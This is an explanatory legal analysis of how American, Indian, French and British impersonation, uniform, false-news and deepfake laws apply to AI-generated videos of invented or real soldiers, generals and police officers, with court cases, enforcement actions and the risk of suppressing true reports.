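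| Law | What the person must do | What else prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 912 | Falsely pretend to be a federal officer or employee | That he acted as one, or used the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or something else of value | 3 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 702 | Wear a US military uniform, or something similar to a distinctive part of one | That he had no authority to wear it | 6 months |
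| 18 U.S.C. 704(b) | Fraudulently claim to hold certain medals or combat badges | Intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit | 1 year |
| 18 U.S.C. 2387 | Urge or try to cause disloyalty, mutiny or refusal of duty in the armed forces | Intent to impair or influence the forces' loyalty, morale or discipline | 10 years |
| New York Penal Law 190.25 | Pretend to be a public servant, in person or online | Intent to make someone submit to the false authority or rely on it | 364 days |
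| California Penal Code 528.5 | Credibly impersonate "another actual person" online without consent | A purpose of harming, intimidating, threatening or defrauding someone | 1 year |

Section 912 contains two offences, which the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.9 False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee (18 U.S.C. § 912)*, presents as alternatives. Someone who poses as a federal officer commits the first by acting as one, even if he gains nothing, and the second by using the pose to demand money, even if the victim refuses to pay.

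New York City police officers work for the city, so section 912 doesn't cover impersonating them. New York's law also covers anyone who "displays" a police uniform, badge or imitation of one without authority, which sounds closer to posting a picture than "wears" does. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the operator wanted someone to submit to the officer or rely on him. A clip of a policeman handcuffing an immigration agent contains no instruction for viewers to follow. The case would be stronger if he announced that a subway line was closed.

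Section 704(b) covers the Medal of Honor, the Purple Heart and several other decorations, including the Combat Infantryman Badge, which one of the fake Portland general's medals resembled. But it applies only to people who claim a decoration for themselves to gain something. Another part of section 704 restricts the trade in medals, according to the U.S. Code, but doesn't cover pictures of them.

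### What "acts as such" means

In 2014 Michael Bonin took a phone call during a film in a Chicago cinema. When other people complained, he told them he was a US Marshal speaking with "the government", showed a gun on his belt, and said that anyone with a problem could take it out in the hall. The police believed him and let him back in. He then raised his arms, showed the gun again and shouted that he had told everyone he was a marshal. A jury convicted him under section 912, and he received three years' probation.

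Bonin appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In its 2019 opinion, *United States v. Bonin*, the court explained that "acts as such" requires an overt act that fits the pretence, even if a real officer would have no authority to do it. In an earlier case, a man committed the offence by wearing a gun in somebody's home while claiming to be an FBI agent.

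Bonin argued that prosecutors should also have to prove that his lie changed somebody's behaviour. The court disagreed, because the statute contains nothing about causation. The government conceded that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on Bonin's state of mind, but the court upheld the conviction because no reasonable jury could have thought his lies were accidental.

A year later the same court decided the case of Jeremy Wade, who had posed as a drug enforcement agent to persuade a woman he used to know to go out with him. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires a false pose and an overt act. But The Federal Docket's *United States v. Jeremy Wade (7th Cir. June 2020)* (2020), a lawyers' summary, defines an overt act as one that *causes* the victim to do something they would not otherwise have done, which is a stricter test than the one in *Bonin*. One way to reconcile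 them is through *United States v. Lepowitch*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision quoted in *Bonin*, which describes an impersonator who "sought to cause" a deceived person to change course. Under that wording, an unsuccessful attempt would be enough.

If courts applied this reading to video, much would depend on what the operator wanted viewers to do. An operator who uses a fake Guardsman to order people off a street is exercising a soldier's authority, or at least pretending to. If the fake Guardsman only grumbles about his unit, the operator is lying about who is speaking but isn't trying to use official power. No court appears to have tested this distinction on an AI-generated clip.

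### Wearing, pretending and the National Guard

Under the U.S. Code, section 702 applies to a person who "wears" a uniform or an imitation of one. Someone who generates a clip by typing a prompt does not wear either. Courts also resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, a principle called the *rule of lenity*. An actor who wears a real uniform in a staged clip could therefore break section 702, while the maker of an identical AI-generated clip would not.

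Section 701 uses broader wording, banning unauthorised photographs and prints "in the likeness of" official badges and insignia. Read literally, it might cover an AI-generated picture of a rank badge, but it would also cover a newspaper photograph of a real one, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

Section 912 can cover pretending to be an invented officer, because it doesn't require the officer to be real. Bonin didn't use the identity of an actual marshal. The requirement that the operator do the pretending is harder to meet. Someone who shares a fake clip of a general is lying about the general but is not claiming to be him. The operator of "Jessica Foster", however, posed as a soldier by writing captions in her voice, much as a person might on the telephone.

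California's online impersonation law has the opposite gap because it protects only an "actual person". It could cover a fake account in a real general's name, but not one in the name of an invented person like Bob.

National Guard members normally serve under their state's governor, but the president can order them into federal service, as Trump did in Los Angeles in June 2025. Someone posing as a Guard soldier on that deployment was therefore posing as a federal soldier. Posing as a Guard soldier during a governor's flood response would probably fall outside section 912. Section 702 could apply in both cases if a real person wore the uniform, because the Army National Guard wears Army uniforms.

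Section 912's phrase "officer or employee" probably covers enlisted soldiers such as Bob, who is supposedly a staff sergeant (E-6). A defendant could argue otherwise, but Congress expressly excluded enlisted members from that phrase in several conflict-of-interest laws in the same title, which would have been unnecessary if the phrase never covered them.

A Pentagon official told Military.com that "impersonating a member of the armed forces is a violation of federal law", according to *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise*. The statement is true of many impersonators, but section 912 also requires an overt act or demand.

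### Free speech

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he was a retired Marine and held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made the claim about the medal a crime regardless of where or why he made it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down because the First Amendment protects many false statements, including some lies. The following year Congress passed the present version of section 704(b), which added the requirement of a tangible benefit.

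The justices disagreed about how strictly to judge laws against lying, but none of them questioned section 912. Four wrote that bans on impersonating officials protect "the integrity of Government processes". Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result but not all of their reasoning, thought such laws were narrow enough because they concern lies more likely to do specific harm.

The Seventh Circuit relied on these remarks in *Bonin*. It assumed that the strictest test applied and found that section 912 passed, mainly because it requires an overt act. Bonin had argued that the law would criminalize people in Halloween costumes and a fired Treasury employee who tells his wife every morning that he is going to work. The court called these examples far-fetched. It noted that, after *Alvarez*, another appeals court had upheld Virginia's law against impersonating police.

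A new law banning realistic videos of invented soldiers would therefore be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It would resemble the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 more than section 912, because it would punish a false picture regardless of its purpose or effect.

*Schacht v. United States* (1970) gives further protection to performers. Daniel Schacht wore parts of an Army uniform in a skit against the Vietnam War outside a military induction centre in Houston. Performers dressed as soldiers fired red liquid from water pistols at someone playing a Vietnamese civilian. Schacht received six months in prison under section 702. Federal law let actors wear uniforms in theatrical productions only if the portrayal did not tend to discredit the armed forces.

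The Supreme Court reversed Schacht's conviction and struck out that condition because it let actors praise the Army in uniform but not criticise it. The Court also accepted that even a crude street skit was a theatrical production. If a court decided that an AI-generated soldier "wears" a uniform, a satirist could still rely on *Schacht*.

### Four clips

#### "Bob"

Bob's operator would be difficult to convict. Sections 702 and 704(b) don't apply, because nobody put on a uniform or is known to have claimed a medal for gain. Section 2387 doesn't apply either, because Bob's chatter about "today's gassing" did not urge any soldier to disobey.

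That leaves the "acts as such" part of section 912. A prosecutor could say that the operator spoke as a federal soldier on duty, and that showing viewers the unit's equipment was an overt act. The defence has the better argument. It could answer that Bob gave no orders, that the operator never claimed to be him, and that the soldier eating a burrito through his mask is evidence of a joke.

#### A named general

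If someone uses their own account to post a deepfake of a named American general announcing that 30,000 soldiers have resigned, as the fake General Subramani did, section 912 is again a poor fit. California's online impersonation law may not apply either, because it requires that people would reasonably believe the defendant *was* the general. Both laws would fit better if the person opened an account in the general's name and used it to issue orders.

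Unlike Bob, the general may have a claim for defamation if the fake damages his reputation, although a judgment two years later would do little to calm a garrison. As a public official, he would have to show that the person responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That should be easy to show against the person who made the fake, but harder against people who only shared it.

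The most serious charge this operator could face is under Section 2387, which carries a sentence of up to ten years. If the fake general tells troops to refuse their duty, the statute's wording fits quite well. If he only says that others have resigned, prosecutors would have to prove that the operator was trying to make more soldiers leave. They would also have to satisfy *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects calls to break the law unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A fake order sent to soldiers facing a crowd might meet that test, but a clip that civilians watch at home probably would not.

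There are good reasons to keep section 2387 narrow. In November 2025, for example, the Pentagon cited the section when it announced a review of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired naval officer who had appeared in a genuine video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders.

#### Declared satire

The creator of "Troops Against Trump" faces little legal risk under these statutes. The satire notice on the account's information page is evidence that its owner did not intend to deceive anyone or pose as a soldier. The soldier's tirade was also political opinion, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

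A stranger who copies the clip and presents it as real also generally commits no federal impersonation offence, unless he adds something like a false order or a request for money. He may well intend to deceive, but he is still not claiming to be the soldier.

#### A soldier who sells subscriptions

Foster's operator faces the greatest risk, because the account was linked to a paid profile. If the operator posed as a soldier on that profile and took money, the conduct fits well with the wording of section 912, which covers a person who "in such pretended character" obtains money. A prosecutor would not need to find any other official act.

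The law professor Eugene Volokh told Military.com that the Constitution generally protects someone who falsely claims to be a soldier and seeks only fame or influence. It does not protect someone who knowingly uses important falsehoods to get money, whether or not AI produced them.

A prosecutor might prefer to charge wire fraud, a federal crime that covers lies told electronically to obtain money and carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to draw someone into a deal can be fraud even without an intent to cause financial loss. That ruling could weaken a defence that subscribers paid for pictures and received them.

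The lie would still have to matter to the buyer. A subscriber might say he paid because he thought he was supporting a real soldier, while the operator might say the subscriber would have paid for any attractive blonde. Any clear notice on the paid site that the soldier was AI-generated would help the operator, but her statement that she was "not a robot" would help the prosecutor. Section 912 wouldn't cover "Emily Hart", the nurse persona created by a medical student, because an ordinary nurse isn't a federal officer. Only the fraud charge would be available in that case.

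### Cloned voices in private messages

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impersonators built trust, then tried to move the conversation to another platform and get into the target's accounts. In December the FBI said the activity went back to at least 2023. Some impersonators had asked for login codes, copies of passports or money transfers.

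Section 912 fits these messages much better than the public clips, because the caller claims to be the official in order to make a particular person do something. Asking for a passport copy is a demand for a document, so the offence may be complete even if the target hangs up.

In June 2025 someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and sent voice messages to at least two of them. Contacting foreign ministers is part of a secretary of state's job, so the "acts as such" part of the federal impersonation law could apply even without a request for money.

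Free speech is less of an obstacle here because *Alvarez* leaves room for laws against fraud and impersonation. The practical obstacle is finding the caller, who may be in a country that won't extradite him. Prosecutors would face the same obstacle with many anonymous clips, but even if they found the operator, they might have no crime to charge.

### Election deepfake laws in court

State legislatures have mostly passed laws about AI-generated depictions of candidates rather than soldiers. How those laws have fared in court still suggests what a law on fake soldiers could do.

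In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

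One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election deepfake sue the person who posted or reposted it. It covered false depictions of candidates, elected officials, election officials and voting equipment if they were likely to cause certain harms. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prominent disclaimer. The law would not normally have covered a clip of an invented soldier insulting a president, because the clip does not falsely show the president saying anything.

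On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the state's AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that political deepfakes threaten it. But the law punished speech that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, let almost anybody sue, and treated content that hurt a candidate differently from content that helped one. A privacy group supporting California compared the law to bans on impersonating government officials, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". Mendez also objected that the law's compulsory disclaimers "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Government, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025).

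Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could punish false speech that interferes with voters, or false statements about when and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates who were harmed to sue. By the same logic, a law against fake officials who announce a false curfew or evacuation would be more likely to survive than one against fake officials in general, because whether a curfew exists is a matter of fact and someone who obeys a false one can be harmed.

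The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a user's report. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez had struck it down earlier that month. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A state law that required platforms to remove fake soldiers would face the same difficulty.

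California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline lists the state's brief in January 2026 and the plaintiffs' answer in March, but no decision. The answer, filed by the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), lists only questions about AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services. That agreement ends if the appeals court throws out the Section 230 judgment, and Mendez might then have to decide the free-speech claims.

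Similar laws in other states have also been challenged in court. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media in January 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Montana's 2025 law required disclaimers on certain AI-generated attack advertisements within 60 days of an election. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge found that the law probably violates the First Amendment, but blocked it only for a former legislator and his political committee. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, which had joined the California case, has also challenged New Mexico's disclosure law. It complains that a label "spoils the joke", according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

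### New laws and bills

Some newer state laws are broader because they aren't limited to elections. In 2025 Washington State made it a crime to knowingly distribute a "forged digital likeness" as genuine in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone. Pennsylvania passed a similar law that year. Both laws could apply when a general's cloned voice is used to ask people for money, but they would not cover Bob, because they define a forged likeness as one of an actual, identifiable individual.

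The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people rights over digital copies of their own voice and appearance, so it would not cover an invented soldier. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and for using AI to impersonate federal officials. It targets the kind of calls the FBI described, which section 912 already largely covers.

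These proposals don't cover public clips of invented officials who resemble no real person. That gap may be worth keeping, since distinguishing Bob from a character in a war film would be as hard under a law as it is with a generator's filter.

### Prosecutions

Prosecutors seldom use section 912. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counts 21 prosecutions from October 2025 through June 2026, a rate of about 28 a year. The figures don't show whether any of the defendants used AI.

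Nobody appears to have faced charges in the United States over a public clip of an AI-generated soldier or police officer. The nearest well-known prosecution was that of Steven Kramer, a political consultant. In January 2024 he arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Mendez's ruling cites the calls as an example of the danger California wanted to prevent.

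New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted he was behind the calls, but argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden had not entered that primary. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Federal regulators had already fined him $6 million under rules on misleading caller identification, which don't apply to TikTok videos.

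## Impersonation and false-news law in India, France and Britain

India, France and Britain also punish people who pose as officials or wear uniforms without permission, but these offences fit AI-generated clips about as badly as the American ones do. Each country also has a law against spreading certain kinds of false information, which can apply no matter who the speaker claims to be.

### India

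India's penal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), replaced a colonial-era code in July 2024. Section 204 covers anyone who pretends to hold a public office and acts, or tries to act, "under colour of such office". The minimum sentence is six months in prison (lawx.in, *Section 204 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*). Section 205 covers dressing like a public servant to be mistaken for one, and section 168 covers doing the same with a soldier's clothes (lawx.in, pages on sections 205 and 168).

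Whether section 205 covers the supposed police sub-inspector who resigned on video in July 2026 depends on how the clip was made. The section fits well if a real man put on a police uniform for the camera, but not if the man was AI-generated, because then nobody wore a uniform.

Section 353 fits videos better. According to LatestLaws' *BNS Section 353. Statements conducing to public mischief*, it covers anyone who "makes, publishes or circulates" a statement, rumour or report that is likely to make a soldier mutiny or fail in his duty. It also covers statements likely to cause public alarm that could lead someone to commit an offence against the state or public order. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent if the effect was likely. The fake General Subramani's announcement of 30,000 resignations is close to a statement likely to make soldiers mutiny or fail in their duty. According to devgan.in's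 *Chapter VIII*, a person who deliberately tries to draw soldiers away from their duty can face life imprisonment under section 159.

Section 353 can apply to true statements as well as false ones. It has an exception for people who reasonably believe what they say and act in good faith, but the exception does not apply if they intend the forbidden effect. A real soldier who truthfully reports an illegal order and urges his comrades to refuse it could therefore be prosecuted.

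#### Blocking orders and the three-hour rule

Indian officials can also have a post removed without prosecuting anyone. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order platforms to block material on grounds such as national security and public order. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts if it ignores an official notice about unlawful material.

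The government amended the rules under this Act on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports that platforms now have three hours to comply with a removal notice, down from 36. The legal writer Raghuvanshi adds that platforms must label synthetic media prominently, embed provenance data, check users' declarations and prevent anyone from removing the labels.

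The amendment covers AI-generated audio and video that viewers could not distinguish from a real person or event. An invented soldier should qualify if he looks real, even if he resembles no existing person. Raghuvanshi lists exclusions for routine editing, accessibility tools and academic use, but not for satire.

The three-hour deadline may do little against the clips that worried India's intelligence agencies, because operators deleted them after a few hours. If an operator posts a clip of a fake soldier at noon, the police see it at two and the platform receives their notice at three, the platform has until six to act. The operator may have deleted the original by then. The rule is more useful against copies, if the police can find them.

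### Enforcement in Delhi and beyond

Delhi Police said they had blocked 400 or more accounts by 25 July. By 28 July, officers had also flagged 450 posts as suspected deepfakes or other AI content, according to राउत (2026), in *'ऑफेंसिव पोस्ट' के खिलाफ कार्रवाई*. The Pioneer's *Police begin crackdown on posts linked to CJP protest targeting PM* (2026) reports that police were also telling users to delete "abusive" and "illegal" posts, so the operation already went beyond fakes.

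On 29 July the police opened a criminal case against several X accounts over "derogatory, malicious and defamatory" posts about Prime Minister Modi. *Delhi Police Book X Handles Over Anti-Modi Posts* (Kaw and Prabhakar, 2026) reports that officers gave X three hours to remove the posts and demanded the users' names, addresses and login records. The charges were criminal intimidation, defamation and an offence under section 353(2). That subsection covers false or alarming reports that stir up hatred between religious, regional or other groups, so it is an odd charge for insults to a prime minister.

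Police made arrests quickly when the suspect lived in India. On 24 July a Facebook post paid tribute to a girl who had supposedly died at the protest site. The next day, police in Surat, Gujarat, arrested a 25-year-old fashion video creator, according to IANS's *Gujarat Police nab video creator for sharing doctored social media content* (2026). The post was a captioned photograph and featured no soldier or police officer.

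A case in Maharashtra did involve a fake officer. It concerned a video in which a man presented as a senior Delhi policeman resigns because he won't tell lies about the students. Delhi Police called the video fake on 28 July. Three days later, a man in Maharashtra saw it on the X account of Bhai Jagtap, a politician from the opposition Congress party, and complained. The state's cyber police opened a case but named no suspect, according to IANS's *FIR registered over AI-generated video shared from Maha Congress leader's social media* (2026). The video may be the one about Deputy Commissioner Sumit Jha, which the Delhi Police had refuted by publishing his original footage.

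By early August, a Delhi Police inquiry that began with foreign deepfakes had expanded to well-known YouTubers who filmed and commented on a protest, and to three digital marketing firms. Singh (2026), in *How social media amplified Jantar Mantar violence and drew police scrutiny*, reports that officers were reviewing livestreams for language that might have encouraged clashes.

### France

Article 433-12 of France's Penal Code punishes anyone who performs an act reserved for the holder of a public office without holding that office. Articles 433-14 and 433-15 cover wearing an official uniform, or one that the public could mistake for a police or military uniform. Article 433-15 also covers "using" a look-alike badge. A prosecutor might try to apply this to a badge in a generated picture, but a court could easily decide that "using" a badge means showing it to somebody.

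Since May 2024, Article 226-8 has prohibited publishing AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the use of AI is obvious or the publisher discloses it. Publishing such material online carries up to two years in prison. Because only a real person can consent, the article would cover a deepfake of a French general but not AI-generated footage of an invented soldier.

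Article 27 of France's press law of 29 July 1881 makes it an offence to publish or reproduce false news in bad faith if it disturbs the public peace or is likely to. The maximum fine is €45,000, or €135,000 if the news could shake the discipline or morale of the army.

#### The coup video

Of these laws, only France's 1881 law comes close to covering the coup video of December 2025. The others do not fit because nobody wore a uniform or carried out an official act, and the reporters and the colonel were not real people whose consent the operator needed. The 1881 law fits better because the report was false and its maker knew it. Prosecutors would still have had to show that the video was likely to disturb the peace, which is harder when the best-known reactions are an African leader's letter and a president's phone call.

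Prosecution would not have taken the video off Facebook that week, even if a conviction had been certain. Criminal courts punish people after an investigation, and the person responsible for the video was a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso.

A 2018 French law lets a judge order the removal of false information within 48 hours, but only in the three months before certain national votes and only if the information could distort the result. No such vote was near. A civil judge can also order measures against harmful online content at other times, but someone has to bring a case, and the government is not known to have tried.

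President Macron wanted an urgent court procedure against false information outside election periods as well, and had already called for one in November.

The coup video would have suited such a procedure, because a judge in Paris could see that the government was still in office. If someone had applied on 9 December, the day the video appeared, a 48-hour limit would have meant a decision by the 11th, six days before the maker deleted it. A judge would find it much harder to rule on a video of an unnamed soldier who says his unit is refusing orders, because the main witness would be the army, which would have something to hide if the soldier were telling the truth.

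### Britain

Section 90 of the Police Act 1996 makes it an offence to impersonate a police officer with intent to deceive, or to make a statement "calculated falsely to suggest" that one is an officer. This is broader than the American federal law because the impostor doesn't have to give an order or ask for money. Someone who ran a British version of the "Jessica Foster" account as a policewoman, and wrote its captions in her voice, could well be guilty, but someone who posts a clip of an invented constable from an ordinary account is not claiming to be that constable.

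Soldiers have less protection. The Uniforms Act 1894, which also covers only people who wear something, makes it an offence for civilians to wear a military uniform without permission, with exceptions for stage plays, music halls and circuses. The usual penalty is a fine, but a person who wears the uniform in a way likely to bring it into contempt can get a month in prison. The US Supreme Court rejected a very similar rule in Daniel Schacht's case.

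The newest offence, under section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, is sending a message that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, and intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience. Recognised news publishers are exempt. During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby falsely claimed on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him. He pleaded guilty and received three months in prison.

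The requirement of intent to harm excludes most known operators. Some invent a weeping soldier to gain followers, and others are making satire. The maker of the French coup video is a harder case because he had partly wanted "to scare people", according to AFP's *The Burkinabe high school student who angered Macron with his AI video*. A British prosecutor could argue that scaring people is psychological harm, though a jury might decide that a brief fright was trivial.

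### What prosecutors must prove

| Law | Real person needed? | Deceit | Intent | Harm | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, s. 204 | No | Pretending to hold an office and acting in it | Knowing the claim is false | None | 3 years |
| India, ss. 168 and 205 | No | Wearing a look-alike uniform | Wanting people to believe it; under s. 205, knowing they probably will is enough | None | 3 months |
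| India, s. 353(1) | No | Not always | Not if the effect is likely | Likely mutiny, neglect of duty or dangerous alarm | 3 years |
| France, art. 433-12 | No | Performing an official act without the office | Acting knowingly | None | 3 years |
| France, art. 226-8 | Yes | AI use neither obvious nor disclosed | Publishing knowingly | None | 2 years online |
| France, 1881 law, art. 27 | No | False news | Bad faith | Actual or likely disturbance | Fine |
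| Britain, Police Act, s. 90(1) | No | Posing as police | Intent to deceive | None | 6 months |
| Britain, Online Safety Act, s. 179 | No | A message the sender knows is false | Intent to harm | Need not occur | 6 months |

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated clip of a soldier saying that his unit is refusing orders during a riot. In India, a prosecutor could argue that the clip was likely to make other soldiers disobey, even if the person who posted it did not intend that. In France, a prosecutor would have to prove bad faith but could ask for the higher fine. In Britain, the person who posted it could admit to fabricating it and still be acquitted if they only wanted views.

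The British offence is therefore the least effective of the three against fake soldiers, though it best protects people who share something they believe is true. A country that wants to convict careless hoaxers has to drop the requirement to prove intent to harm, but a broader offence can also cover much else, as the Indian law does.

### Operators abroad

The BNS lets India try its citizens for offences committed anywhere, as Solvifytech's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023* explains. It also covers foreigners abroad who target a computer in India, but a misleading video targets viewers rather than computers. Britain's false communications offence covers acts abroad only if the sender habitually lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or is a company formed there.

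France can claim jurisdiction if part of an offence happens on its territory, which arguably includes people there watching a video. It would still need to get hold of the suspect. Extradition treaties usually require an offence punishable by at least a year in prison, and the 1881 law carries only a fine. AFP notes that Burkina Faso's military rulers have distanced themselves from France, so they would be unlikely to help.

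A platform is easier to reach than the person who posted the video because it has offices, revenue and lawyers in the country. India relies on removal notices and the threat that a platform will lose its immunity for what users post. In France, the main tool against a large platform is the EU's Digital Services Act. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if its systems for dealing with illegal content are inadequate. But a video of an invented soldier counts as illegal content only if it breaks some law, so the narrow British offence also limits what Ofcom can do.

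TikTok could have stopped the Burkinabe teenager's payment without any need for extradition, but he would have lost only seven euros. TikTok does not normally pay creators in Africa, and he told AFP that he had found a way round this. At least five people asked about his coaching in the week or so after the video spread. If each bought one hour at ten euros, he made about seven times as much from them, and no platform could withhold that money.

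Unlike most American impersonation law, the false-information laws of all three countries can cover a local person who reposts someone else's video. British law protects a sharer who believes the video, and French law protects one who acts in good faith. India's exception also requires reasonable grounds for the belief, so a person who shares a fake resignation video three days after the police have debunked it has a weaker claim to the exception.

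People who share fakes locally are the easiest to arrest, which can distort enforcement. Indian officials blamed Pakistan for much of the campaign but could do no more than block accounts there, while a man in Surat was in custody within about a day. His arrest may have been justified, but it did not show who made the fake generals.

### True reports of police conduct

The main objection to these powers is that a government can use them against accurate reports of what its own forces have done. There is much evidence for this in India.

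On 26 July 2026, hours after the student protest ended, the journalist Yaqut Ali posted an interview with a former spokesperson of the protest movement about the online abuse of an activist. The interview, which didn't mention Modi, became unavailable in India within minutes. Ali posted it again from a second account, with the same result, and a third copy lasted seven or eight hours. The notice he received cited the Information Technology Act. The content creator Jyoti Yadav also lost several videos, including interviews with a student activist and an opposition member of parliament.

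More restrictions followed in October, when protesters in Delhi demanded the resignation of the chief election commissioner. An Instagram video of a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her had more than 10 million views when Meta restricted it, according to Ali's *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters* (2026). Facebook also restricted a news report in which a journalist accused the police of ignoring an attack on women protesters, although the report stayed up on X. In its notice, Facebook attributed the decision to an automated system that had found a breach of the IT Rules. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), a record kept by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, lists journalists, opposition politicians and people sharing jokes among those affected.

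That month, police arrested a 24-year-old man from Haryana over an AI-generated video, presented as security-camera footage, of an officer harassing a journalist at a protest, according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana man, 24, arrested for deepfake CCTV image of cop harassing journalist* (2026). A woman journalist had in fact complained of harassment, and *Students, creators, journalists* (Rout, 2026) reports that police arrested 17 people who were demanding that the police open a case. Neither the fake footage nor its exposure is evidence about whether her complaint is true, but people who hear only that "the video was AI" may conclude that she made the complaint up.

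France has had a similar dispute that did not involve AI. In 2021 its Constitutional Council struck down a new offence of helping to identify an on-duty police officer with obvious intent to harm the officer, because its wording was too vague. Journalists had feared that police would use an earlier version to stop people filming them.

#### The Indian government's reply

Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau says most takedowns in the last two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. But SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after this year's youth protests was political.

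Both claims could be true. If 100,000 of those 5.44 million items were political, they would make up less than 2% of the total but could still include most of the videos that mattered to protesters. The Meta figure also only runs to June, before the march on Parliament. Outsiders can't check, because officials did not answer a freedom-of-information request about the notices they send through a government portal called Sahyog.

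Officials also argue that they must act quickly. "The longer it remains on social media, the greater the damage it can cause," one said in *Intelligence Agencies Warn of Deepfake Campaign Targeting Army*. False stories about troops kept appearing. On 23 October 2026, an account that the Indian Army linked to Pakistan claimed that soldiers had killed two young protesters. The Army replied that the footage showed security personnel at a university hunger strike six days earlier, where no casualties had been reported, according to IANS's *Indian Army debunks claims on Pakistan-linked account about 'crackdown' on CJP* (2026).

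The need for speed is a good argument for removing a fake general within hours, but a poor one for blocking an interview about online abuse after the protests have ended. A prosecutor must prove a criminal offence in court, whereas a blocking notice takes effect before anything is proved, and the user may never learn who sent it. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes how little recourse users have against notices under section 79(3)(b).

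India could keep the three-hour removal deadline and still make abuse harder by telling each user which office requested the removal and which statement was false, and by having an independent body review the decision within a day or two. The police could attach the original footage for a fake like Deputy Commissioner Jha's resignation, but for the video of the woman at the pole, they would have to identify something false in it.
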